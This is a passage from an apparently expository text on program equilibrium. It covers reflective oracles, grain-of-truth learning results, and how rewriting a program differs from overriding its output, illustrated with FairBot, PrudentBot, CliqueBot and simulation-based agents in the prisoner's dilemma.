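Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle with these properties exists for all such questions at once. They use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Nash used the finite-dimensional version to prove that games have equilibria. More than one oracle can have these properties. For example, suppose two programs each cooperate if the oracle's output is that the other cooperates with probability above 1/2. Both may then cooperate always, never or half the time, depending on the oracle.

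Adding a 5% chance of cooperating without checking the other program would still leave two possible answers. The programs could both cooperate all the time, or both cooperate only 5% of the time. Oesterheld's simulation leads to a single answer because it copies the other program's exact probability, so differences shrink at each step. A threshold at 1/2 can instead turn a small difference in probability into a complete change of answer.

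An agent can also use the oracle to choose the act with the better expected consequences. Fallenstein and colleagues define these consequences by replacing the agent's output while keeping the other agents' programs unchanged. They prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. Both agents therefore defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and in a coordination game the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium they play.

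*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that learn about each other over time. Each agent's beliefs must give some probability to the others' actual strategies, which depend on similar beliefs. The paper uses a suitable oracle to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. Agents with such beliefs come close to a Nash equilibrium in known repeated games. A program can compute ever closer approximations to the oracle's answers, but it cannot compute how close they are.

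*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a related oracle exists for agents that predict a universe containing themselves. In both theories a shared oracle makes the agents' beliefs consistent, but this does not explain how separately built agents would come to share one.

### Rewriting a program or overriding its output

As with programs that call each other, rewriting a program differs from overriding one of its outputs. The table shows how often A cooperates when someone rewrites B before the game and when someone changes only B's final output. In the joint simulation, both agents start by cooperating and defect once they have seen a defection.

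| Method | No intervention | B rewritten to always defect | Only B's final output changed to "defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random stopping, ε = 0.05 | always | 5% of the time | always |
| Joint simulation, 1% chance of refusal | always | 1% of the time | always |
| Proof search by two FairBots | always | never | always |
| Copying through a reflective oracle | always, never or half the time | never | same as without intervention |

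Changing B's final output never affects A, because A responds to B's code or to simulations of B. To represent this, a cyclic model needs another variable for B's actual output, with an arrow from B's program and no arrow to A.

For the randomly stopping programs, the cyclic equations correctly predict the effect of a rewrite. If B cooperates with probability q, then A cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. The method also works for some groups of three. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, each program usually picks one of the other two at random and copies it. If someone rewrites one program so that it always defects, each of the others defects with probability r, where r = (1 − ε)/2 + r(1 − ε)/2. For ε = 0.05, r is about 90%.

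The equations A = B and B = A also predict what a FairBot does when its opponent always cooperates or always defects, but they do not predict that two FairBots cooperate. A model with exactly one solution under every intervention could not predict this either. Rewriting either FairBot as a defector makes the other defect, so by reversibility both would defect in such a model without an intervention.

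Some programs respond to more than what their opponent does in the current game. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take advantage of programs that cooperate with everyone. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and, using slightly stronger axioms, that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. Two PrudentBots cooperate. But if someone rewrites one of them so that it always cooperates, the other defects. The rewrite sets one program's output to the value it already had but changes the other program's choice, which violates composition.

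We can restore composition by using a separate variable for what each program does against each possible opponent. Changing only B's reply to A then leaves B's reply to the constant defector as it was, and A still cooperates. These variables are enough for FairBot and PrudentBot, because Barasz and colleagues prove that programs of their type respond only to how their opponents behave. But CliqueBot defects if someone rewords its opponent's code without changing what the code does, so a model of two CliqueBots needs the text of each program as a variable.
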